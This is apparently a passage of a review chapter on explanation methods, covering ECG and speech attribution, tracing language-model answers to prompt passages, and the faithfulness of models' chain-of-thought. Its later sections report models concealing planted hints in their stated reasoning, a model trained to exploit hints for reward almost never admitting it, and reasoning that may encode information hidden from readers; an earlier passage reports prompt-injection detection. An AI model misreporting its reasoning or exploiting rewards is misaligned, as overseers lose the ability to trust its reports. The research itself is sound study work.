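In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods, 11 of them white-box, on real ECGs. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights. The average correlation between maps from different models ranged from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad also did best when the researchers altered the 30% of each recording that a method scored highest, which reduced the models' performance to chance. But it partly failed a third test of reliability, because its maps still somewhat resembled the originals after the researchers randomised all the weights.

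Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, observes that researchers build new synthetic data for each study. Baer's software generates series with planted patterns, including series with several features, so other researchers could use it to repeat the 2020 test. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) makes the more basic objection that no flat list of scores can faithfully explain a time-series model as a whole, and proposes judging global explanations by a graph of dependencies instead.

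### Segments and realistic replacements

Many methods now remove whole segments of a series, which solves the problem of redundant neighbours in the freezer example. They still have to fill the gap, usually with a flat line, noise or an average. Menadjiev and colleagues' method, GRAIL, instead divides a heartbeat into the waves that cardiologists name and generates a realistic substitute for each missing wave. It then calculates Owen values, a version of Shapley values for parts that belong to groups. It also treats the patient's age and sex as parts.

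Explanations that also score inputs other than the waveform, such as age, can reveal influences that a heat map over the waveform cannot. For a model that detects thickened heart muscle, age had a higher average score than any ECG wave and ranked first for 25 of the 40 recordings.

The evidence that GRAIL is more faithful depends on how the test fills the gaps left by removed parts. Menadjiev and colleagues removed each part of an ECG, measured the change in the model's output and correlated the changes with the scores each method gave the parts. With realistic substitutes in the gaps, GRAIL's correlation was 0.83 and the best competitor's was 0.66. With a simpler, unrealistic filler, GRAIL's correlation was 0.37, and eight of the 12 competitors did better. Each method tends to do well when the test removes parts the way the method does. GRAIL also works less well when software, rather than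 experts, has to find the segments, which lowered its correlation to 0.50 in the test with realistic substitutes. Menadjiev and colleagues have yet to test whether the explanations help doctors.

### ECG explanations judged by clinicians

Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025), in *UniCoMTE*, did consult clinicians. Their model-agnostic method produces counterfactuals for a network that detects six heart conditions from 12-lead ECGs. It finds a similar recording that the network classifies as normal, then searches for the fewest segments that, when copied into the patient's recording, change the network's output to "normal". On average, it copied about three segments. SHAP, by contrast, would assign a score to each of the 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 values in the recording.

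Seven clinicians specialising in cardiology rated how well each counterfactual clarified the diagnostic criteria, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The average was 3.69. Four cases received mostly negative ratings, and three of these concerned sinus bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat. In two of those three, the altered recording still had a rate of about 50 beats per minute, so the clinicians did not consider the problem corrected.

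Those two cases may reflect flaws in the network more than in the explanation. If the network did classify a recording with 50 beats per minute as normal, the clinicians marked down the counterfactual for faithfully exposing a flaw. Their ratings measure medical plausibility, not faithfulness. The study has other weaknesses. The clinicians did not rate LIME or SHAP for comparison, one of them was a co-author, and the paper gives the number of cases as 47 in one place and 60 in another.

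Clinicians have been less enthusiastic about heat maps. Arends and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians rated ECG saliency maps at 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, such maps mostly reassure clinicians and seldom change how they treat patients. Tests with clinicians are uncommon. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review of explanation research in cardiology in which only 11% of studies involved clinicians as experts and 43% did not assess the quality of explanations.

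### Speech and other sounds

Few explanation papers deal with audio. Researchers usually convert a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and apply methods designed for images. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026), which concerns detecting faulty machines by their sound, notes that most studies judge the resulting heat maps by eye.

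Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025). They trained a speech model nine times on each of three tasks: identifying a speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and classifying spoken commands. The nine versions averaged at least 99% accuracy and nearly always agreed. They then measured how much the top-scoring 20% of each recording overlapped between versions. Random scores would overlap by about 20%.

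Even Integrated Gradients, generally the most consistent method, had an overlap of no more than 50% on most tasks. LIME was barely better than chance when it altered slices of 10 milliseconds. Averaging the scores within each word did not help, but removing whole words did, at least for spoken commands. The freezer example shows why these two approaches differ. Each of the 60 leave-one-out scores is zero, so their average is also zero, but replacing all 60 readings together turns off the alarm.

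No explanation method was consistently reliable for models that identify speakers or their gender, where the evidence is probably spread over the whole recording. Some of the disagreement between explanations may reflect real differences between models, because two equally accurate models can rely on different features of a voice. Shen and colleagues assumed that their models used similar features, but had no ground truth to check this against. On speech, the methods worked best when the task depended on particular words and so resembled text classification.

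## How can a generated answer be traced to parts of its prompt?

When a language model answers a question using documents in its prompt, a reader may want to know which sentence led to the answer. The obvious approach is to remove sentences and see how the output changes. Because the output is a string of tokens instead of a single score, the investigator must first choose a numerical measure of how much two answers differ.

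This choice is difficult because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers, and many of them mean the same thing. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A doctor would treat these as the same advice, but they differ almost everywhere when compared token by token.

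Answers also vary between runs, because models usually choose each token at random from a set of likely ones. If an investigator deletes a word and gets a different answer, the deletion may not be the cause. Testing altered prompts can also be slow and expensive. A classifier needs one quick run per altered input, but a language model may have to write a whole new answer each time, and the owners of commercial models charge for every one.

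### Choosing a number to explain

One option is to keep the original answer fixed and calculate how probable it is under the altered prompt. If the prompt is $x$ and the answer $y$ has tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, its log-probability is

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The model doesn't have to write anything new, and random variation between answers no longer matters. But the investigator needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return.

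The other option is to let the model write a new answer and measure its similarity to the original. This needs only the model's text output, but the result depends on the similarity measure. It also hides the influence of a misleading sentence that made the original answer less likely. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, similarity starts at its maximum, so deleting a sentence can't raise it and no sentence gets a negative leave-one-out score. The log-probability of the original answer does reveal this influence, because it rises when the misleading sentence is deleted.

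*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared the two options. Its framework, MExGen, can use any of six functions to turn an answer into a number. One is the average log-probability per token of the original answer, and the other five compare texts. The researchers used several of these functions to rank the parts of news articles by their importance to a small model's summaries. They then removed the top-ranked parts and measured the effect with three of the functions in turn. Rankings generally did best when measured with the function that had produced them, but those based on log-probability did well on all three measures. The researchers therefore recommend log-probability where it is available. Where it isn't, their best substitute was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in two texts.

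In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company, significantly more participants thought that explanations from the substitute, BERTScore, showed how the model had produced its summary. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss, but the survey is weak evidence for this because participants could judge only whether an explanation was plausible. They saw an article, a summary and highlighting, and had no way to check which passages had affected the model.

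### When either of two passages is enough

Suppose a prompt contains two passages, and either one is enough for the model to answer a question. The answer's log-probability is −0.1 (a probability of about 90%) with one or both passages, and −4.1 (about 2%) with neither. Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of −0.1 − (−0.1) = 0. Shapley values average each passage's contribution over both orders of adding them. The first passage added raises the log-probability by 4.0 and the second adds nothing, so each passage gets 2.0.

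Now suppose the model needs both passages, perhaps because one names a film's director and the other gives the director's birthplace. The log-probability is −0.1 with both and −4.1 otherwise. The table compares the two cases. The interaction is the score with both passages, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither.

| | Either passage is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
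| Leave-one-out score of each passage | 0 | 4.0 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Interaction | −4.0 | +4.0 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so someone who wants to shorten the prompt can't use them to decide whether a passage is safe to cut. Leave-one-out works for cutting a single passage, but in the first case it would wrongly imply that cutting both is also safe. The interaction distinguishes the cases, but measuring it for every pair of sentences in a long document takes far more runs.

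Repeating a fact across passages lowers each passage's score. If ten passages contain the same fact, each gets a Shapley value of 0.4. A method that keeps or drops each passage at random with equal probability gives each an expected score of about 0.008, because dropping one passage matters only when the other nine are also missing, which happens in one case out of 512.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) adapted LIME to generated answers in *ContextCite*, using the probability of the original answer as the target. They call the supplied documents the context.

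1. Generate an answer and select the statement to explain, which may be one sentence or the whole answer.
2. Split the context into sentences. Paragraphs, whole documents or single words also work.
3. Make a set of altered contexts, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. Usually 32 are enough.
4. For each altered context, calculate the probability $p$ of the original statement, given the question and whatever came before the statement in the answer.
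5. Convert each probability to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the list of sentences kept. Its coefficients are the scores.

Writing $v_i$ for the list of ones and zeros that records which sentences the $i$th context keeps, and $g(v_i)$ for the resulting log-odds, the last step is

$$\arg\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(v_i)-w^{T}v_i-b\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

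The final term is the Lasso penalty, as in LIME. Log-odds suit a linear model because they can take any value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. When an answer is improbable, as most long answers are, its log-odds almost equal its log-probability.

ContextCite needs few runs because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences in the context. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough to identify the two mainly responsible for the answer. The effects of those two sentences roughly added up, so a linear model was appropriate.

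When either of two passages is enough to produce the answer, their effects are not additive. An unpenalised linear fit to the answer's log-probabilities in all four possible contexts gives each passage a reasonable score of 2.0, but it also predicts a log-probability of +0.9 when both are present, which would mean a probability of about 2.5. With ten copies of the same fact, the chance that any of 32 random contexts lacks all of them is only about 3%, so ContextCite would most likely give every copy a score near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect trouble in such cases and advise users to test the linear model's predictions on a few altered contexts set aside for that purpose. Those contexts would almost always include a copy too, so the test would probably not reveal the problem.

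### How well ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers from two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news articles to summarise. They measured how far a statement's log-probability fell after they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing random sets of sentences.

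With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each sentence, so no method can beat it at finding the single most influential one. But it needs a run for every sentence, and the Wikipedia articles had 166 sentences on average and as many as 872. Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a method that works on one model may not work on another. Single words were harder to score than sentences, perhaps because an answer depends on more of them and their effects are less independent.

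These measures test faithfulness more directly than human annotations can, but both they and the method rely on the assumption that deleting a sentence removes only its information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a counterexample: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

An ordinary citation identifies a source that supports a statement, while a ContextCite score is meant to identify the text that caused the model to produce it. If the model misreads a sentence, no source supports the resulting error, but ContextCite can still find the misread sentence. A sentence that fully supports a statement may score near zero because the model had already learned the fact in training.

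One practical use is to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of 22 computer-optimised attacks on the same model, and 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. That explanation was probably right, because the model also refused when the researchers removed the attack.

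Cohen-Wang and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B answer questions again with only the sentences ContextCite ranked highest in its prompt, and its answers improved on two datasets. Removing the other sentences can't help when the model has used the wrong ones, because ContextCite keeps those. The improvement therefore suggests that the model had often used the right sentences but misinterpreted them amid irrelevant text.

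### Methods that need only the model's text

ContextCite only works on services that provide token probabilities. Prompting the model to identify the sentence it used takes little compute, but the reply is also generated text and may be wrong. Several methods instead alter the prompt and compare the answers.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes tokens from the prompt, has the model answer each shortened version, and measures how similar each new answer is to the original by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. A token's score is the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent. The method always includes the prompts that lack exactly one token and can add random combinations. Giving every combination equal weight produces the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value that the name suggests. Without random combinations, the method ranks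 tokens in the same order as leave-one-out.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared TokenSHAP's estimates with Shapley values calculated in full, and found that adding random combinations clearly improved accuracy only once they covered about 40% of all possible combinations. Each combination requires a separate answer from the model, so this means roughly 400 answers for a ten-token prompt and 400,000 for a twenty-token one. In their main test, they inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these words scored lower than the real ones. The real words scored higher by an average of 0.033 with TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 when scores were assigned at random. Random scores should produce a gap near zero, so chance may account for a good part of TokenSHAP's result.

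MExGen limits the number of runs by scoring sentences first and then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. The number of runs is proportional to the number of parts, for example ten runs per part. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, scoring the sentences of a passage and then the words of the top-ranked sentence. One version, L-SHAP, saves runs by removing only neighbouring parts together. If two passages contain the same fact but are far apart, L-SHAP never removes both together, so it gives each a score of zero, as leave-one-out does.

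Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the standard method for text in the SHAP software, by removing up to 20% of the tokens in each method's order of importance and measuring the effect on the answer. With C-LIME, the version of MExGen based on LIME, the effect was 37% to 39% larger than with PartitionSHAP on summaries from a small model, but only 3% to 7% larger on answers to questions and on summaries from a bigger model that returned only text. On the small model, even leave-one-out applied to MExGen's sentences and phrases beat PartitionSHAP, so dividing the prompt into better units probably produced much of the gain there. On the bigger model, leave-one-out did worse than PartitionSHAP, which suggests that removing several parts together is worth the extra runs.

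*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) also fits a linear model to altered prompts, to predict how far each new answer is in meaning from the original. The researchers marked the important words in ten prompts by hand and tested gSMILE with 64 altered versions of each. The ROC-AUC for the marked words (0.5 is chance) was 0.84 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, and 0.88 for Claude 2.1. But adding one irrelevant token to the end of each prompt changed which words gSMILE rated as important. The overlap between the old and new sets was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.45 for the other two, where 1 means identical sets.

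Dehghani and colleagues also report a faithfulness score of 0.994, but they use the word "faithfulness" in an unusual way. Their score is the correlation, across three models, between published accuracy on a benchmark and gSMILE's ROC-AUC. Three unrelated pairs of numbers have about a 7% chance of producing a correlation that high. More importantly, the correlation is not evidence that the highlighted words influenced any answer.

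### Separating an effect from random variation

With TokenSHAP and gSMILE, ordinary variation between answers can look like the effect of a word. Rauba and colleagues designed their method, DBSA, to prevent this. It replaces a word, in turn, with several of the words closest to it in meaning, collects many answers to the original prompt and to each altered one, and converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then checks whether answers to different prompts differ more than answers to the same prompt do. This gives an effect size and a p-value for each word. For a prompt of 20 words, with three substitutes per word and ten answers per prompt, this would take 610 answers.

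Substituting a similar word avoids the broken sentences that deletion produces, but a word that is essential to an answer can still score low if its synonyms work equally well. DBSA's scores can't be tested for accuracy because nobody knows the correct ones, so Rauba and colleagues rely on examples. In one, about clinical advice, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. They concluded that the model was stable, but there may have been too few answers to detect an effect.

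### RoPE-LIME

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) needs only one answer from the closed model. It then uses an open model with about 8 billion parameters to calculate the probability of that answer under altered prompts, and fits a weighted linear model to the results, as in LIME. To measure how close each altered prompt is to the original, it uses the open model's rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which represent word order and give the method its name.

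Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE on 50 general-knowledge questions, using 60 altered prompts for each. They marked the five most influential words in each question by hand. RoPE-LIME had an average ROC-AUC of 0.56, slightly above chance. gSMILE, applied to GPT-4o mini, scored 0.43, below chance and about half of what Dehghani and colleagues had reported on ten prompts. The two studies used different models and prompts, and the important words are more obvious in a prompt such as "What is the meaning of life?", from the gSMILE paper, than in an exam question. Even so, the drop shows that a result on so few prompts establishes little.

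RoPE-LIME did better at finding evidence in longer contexts. On questions with several documents, its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.89, depending on the number of sentences, compared with 0.45 to 0.77 for leave-one-out. Picov and Goru chose the best settings for each length on the same questions they used for the comparison, so these figures are somewhat inflated. They also counted sentences as correct if people had marked them as evidence, though a model may not have used those sentences.

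A more serious problem is that RoPE-LIME describes the open model rather than the closed one. Suppose the closed model had learned a fact in training and the open one had not. The open model would need the passage containing the fact, so the explanation would credit that passage even if it had no effect on the closed model's answer. Picov and Goru did not test whether the two models depend on the same parts of a prompt, and the evidence from DBSA is discouraging. Rauba and colleagues ranked words by importance for seven models, and the rank correlations between models ranged from −0.07 (GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B) to 0.44. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the correlations fluctuated when they used few answers, and models may agree more about whole sentences than about single words. Still, anyone who uses a substitute model should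 first show that it responds to the prompt as the original does.

The table summarises what each method requires. The tests differed too much for the last column to serve as a ranking.

| Method | Access to the explained model | Runs of that model per explanation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Token probabilities | 32, with the answer fixed | Matched or beat leave-one-out, attention and gradients |
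| MExGen (C-LIME) | Text, or probabilities if available | For example, 10 per part of the prompt | 3% to 39% larger effect than PartitionSHAP |
| TokenSHAP | Text | One new answer per token, plus random combinations | Gap of 0.033 between real and inserted words (random scores: 0.017) |
| gSMILE | Text | 32 to 1,024 new answers | ROC-AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on ten prompts, 0.43 in a later test |
| DBSA | Text | Many new answers per word | No accuracy test |
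| RoPE-LIME | Text | One answer, then 60 runs of an open model | ROC-AUC of 0.56 on short questions |

### Noise in place of deletion

An investigator with access to a model's internals can add random noise to the list of numbers that represents a token instead of deleting the token. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) searches for the most noise that each token can receive without changing the model's next word. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and records how far the probability of the next word falls. Because this noise is too weak to change the prediction, the altered prompt stays closer to what the model normally processes. Users of a commercial service can't apply this white-box method because they can send only words.

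Noiser had the highest average faithfulness on all three tasks the researchers tried, with six open models. On continuing biographies, for example, it scored 5.6, compared with 3.7 for deleting tokens one at a time (zero is no better than random). The test favours Noiser because both corrupt the tokens' internal representations instead of deleting words. On another task, the scores of eight of the nine rival methods are identical to four decimal places for two Gemma models, which suggests a copying error. Noiser also explains only one token at a time, and the biography continuations were only ten tokens long.

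### Prompts that combine text and images

Some language models can answer questions about a photograph. To trace such an answer to parts of the prompt, researchers can blur part of the picture, delete words from the question, or do both. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests explanations in a typical way: it ranks the parts of the input by their scores, divides them into at most 20 groups, and removes one group after another while tracking the model's response. One version of the test alters only the image, and the other alters both the image and the question. Free-form answers have no simple equivalent of a classifier's accuracy, so *DEX-AR* (2026) uses perplexity, which rises as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens falls.

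Testing one type of input at a time can give the wrong result. A model asked for the colour of a banana in a picture may answer "yellow" from the question alone. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, found that models often have this kind of redundancy, as in the example where either of two passages is enough. If the investigator blurs the banana, the answer stays the same, and an explanation that credited the banana scores worse on the test, even if the model did use it.

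As a result, tests that altered images and tests that altered text produced essentially unrelated rankings of explanation methods, with a rank correlation of −0.06. Ky and colleagues propose measuring only the joint effect of image and text, which for two inputs is the interaction in the table of passages. They compared eight explanation methods across three models and three datasets. By this measure, methods designed for these models did worse than older methods based on attention weights. The newer methods focused too much on whatever stood out in the image.

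The problem affects explanations as well as the tests. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that separate explanations of the image and the text misrepresent any model that combines them. *GridVQA-X* (2026) provides evidence for this. Widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish models known to rely on the spatial relations between objects from models known to solve the same task using shortcuts.

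*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* reports that reasoning tasks and tasks that involve locating things in a picture tend to need both the image and the text, while questions of expert knowledge rely more on language alone. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* reports a similar division across 26 models. A test made up mostly of knowledge questions will therefore make image explanations look less important than a test about the positions of objects would.

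### Long answers and tool use

The best evidence for these methods comes from short outputs. The summaries in the ContextCite tests had at most three sentences, and many of the other answers were a few words long. Both targets are less informative for longer answers. Suppose a 200-token answer contains one figure from a report, and deleting the report lowers that token's log-probability by 4. The average over the answer falls by only 0.02. The similarity between two long answers has the same weakness, and random differences in wording also affect it.

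Explaining one statement at a time solves the problem of averaging, but it can miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite can trace the first sentence to the year of birth in the context. The second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place during the calculation, so removing the year from the context barely changes the second sentence's probability. In a long argument, most statements depend on earlier ones, and many would appear to have no source. An investigator could treat the earlier statements as sources too and trace each of them, but errors could accumulate at every step.

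Tool use lengthens the chain further, since an assistant may search the web, read a page and search again before writing its answer. A phrase in the user's request can determine the first search without directly affecting the final wording. Deleting that phrase while keeping the search results fixed will make it seem unimportant. Rerunning the whole process would capture its influence, but 32 altered requests with ten steps each would take 320 steps, and the search results might change in the meantime. Horovicz and Goldshmidt left even conversations with several turns to future work, and the tests of all six methods in the table above used a single prompt and a single answer.

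## Can a language model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

A user can ask a language model why it gave its answer instead of altering the prompt many times. This takes one more query and needs no access to weights or token probabilities. Image classifiers can't be questioned this way because they return only scores for labels. But the model's reply is also generated text. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people justifying their decisions, so they can produce a plausible justification whether or not it describes how they reached the answer.

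Asking a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that such requests can make a model's answers less accurate. It also notes that explanations, like answers, vary between runs, so a single explanation is weak evidence about how the model usually decides.

### Reasoning before an answer and justification after it

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or justify an answer it has already given. Researchers call the first kind of account a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones. A chain of thought can affect the answer because each token depends on the ones before it. A later justification can't affect the answer, although it may still correctly describe what caused it.

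In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted reasons into models' chains of thought. The insertions reliably changed the outputs, but the models' later explanations seldom mentioned them, and almost never did when the inserted reason was extreme. A model's explanation can therefore omit reasoning that changed its output.

A chain of thought can also mislead. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways. The model may settle on an answer first and then write steps that lead to it. Researchers test for this by planting a cue and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The model may also need the extra computation that writing more tokens allows, while the words describe something else. To test for this, researchers edit or remove the reasoning and check whether the answers get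 worse. Finally, the model may use its choice of words to encode information that a reader can't see. Researchers test for this by paraphrasing the reasoning and again checking whether the answers get worse.

### Planting a cue

In a planted-cue test, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

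Miles Turpin and colleagues established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that their cues included answers attributed to an expert and patterns in the positions of the correct options. These cues shifted models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention the cues. Turpin's group also took ambiguous questions about two people from an existing test for social bias and added weak evidence about each person. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) write in *Walk the Talk?* that models could use this evidence to rationalise choices that depended on the social group.

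In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so greater length did not indicate a more faithful account. Chen's group also found that after further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

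Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, excluding one category that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged depending on the hint, and 69.7% did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the models' size. A second procedure searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other models.

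| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

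The professor's opinion has the highest rate in the keyword-search column and the second-lowest in the column based on Claude's judgments. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the opinion. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often didn't present the opinion as a reason for the answer.

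DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of disclosure. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) also links the result to how the cue reaches the model. Disclosure rates therefore depend on the study as well as the model, which makes them hard to compare across studies.

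By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. That interpretation may be too strong, since the prompt told the models to select an option and did not ask them to explain it. Still, a user who can't see the chain of thought would usually not learn about the hint.

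Planted cues also become less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test works only if the cue misleads the model, which happens less often with stronger models. The test also covers only influences that researchers thought to plant.

### Comparing stated influences with measured ones

Matton and colleagues instead measure the influence of everything the question already contains. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

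To apply this idea to a whole dataset, a second language model lists the concepts in each question, such as the applicants' ages, and writes versions of the question with one concept changed or removed. If $x$ is the question, $Y$ the answer and $V$ the set of altered versions for concept $C$, the concept's effect is

$$\text{effect}(C)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x'\in V}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x')\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr).$$

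The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the model's answers have the same distribution for both versions, and grows as the distributions become more different. The researchers then measure how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the measured effects and these rates across its concepts. A score of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects. The method needs only sampled answers, so it works on closed models.

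The table gives average scores for 30 questions from Turpin's social-bias task and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and the individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the question no longer mentioned wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64, compared with 0.03 for their tasks, yet every explanation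 mentioned the tasks and none mentioned wealth. The explanations were therefore unfaithful, although refusing to choose was reasonable. Matton and colleagues attribute the effect of wealth to safety training that discourages judgements about social groups.

The measurements depend on the second model, here GPT-4o, which sometimes made mistakes when rewriting questions. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, much as leave-one-out fails when either of two passages is enough on its own. An earlier paper, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), tested models' claims about which words mattered and found that the accuracy of those claims depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

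### Predicting answers to related questions

An explanation that leaves something out may still help a reader predict what the model will do. Mayne and colleagues tested this on 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, into questions with two possible answers. They paired each question with a second one, based on another real record that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, with and without its explanation for the first.

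If $a_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}.$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has eliminated 30% of the errors. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. They were lowest for the moral dilemmas (6% on average) and highest for a diabetes dataset (43%). Replacing the explanations with chains of thought led to the same conclusions.

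To test whether the gains came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. The substitutes provided about 90% of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the explained model's reasoning. The difference is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack, but most of the gain could come from any sensible argument for the answer.

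Between 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

The study does not establish that people would benefit, because the predictors were language models. The questions had only two possible answers. The models explaining their answers had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model that was trying to hide something.

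### TRUE and the blind verifier

In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) treats an explanation as a procedure that someone else should be able to carry out. A model writes its reasoning as a list of operations, without intermediate values or the final answer. A verifier receives the list but not the question. Within the verifier, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) interprets the steps, and conventional software does the arithmetic and rule matching. Yang calls the explanation trustworthy if this produces the correct answer.

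The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini's own explanations on 200 questions per dataset, averaged over four ways of prompting for the reasoning.

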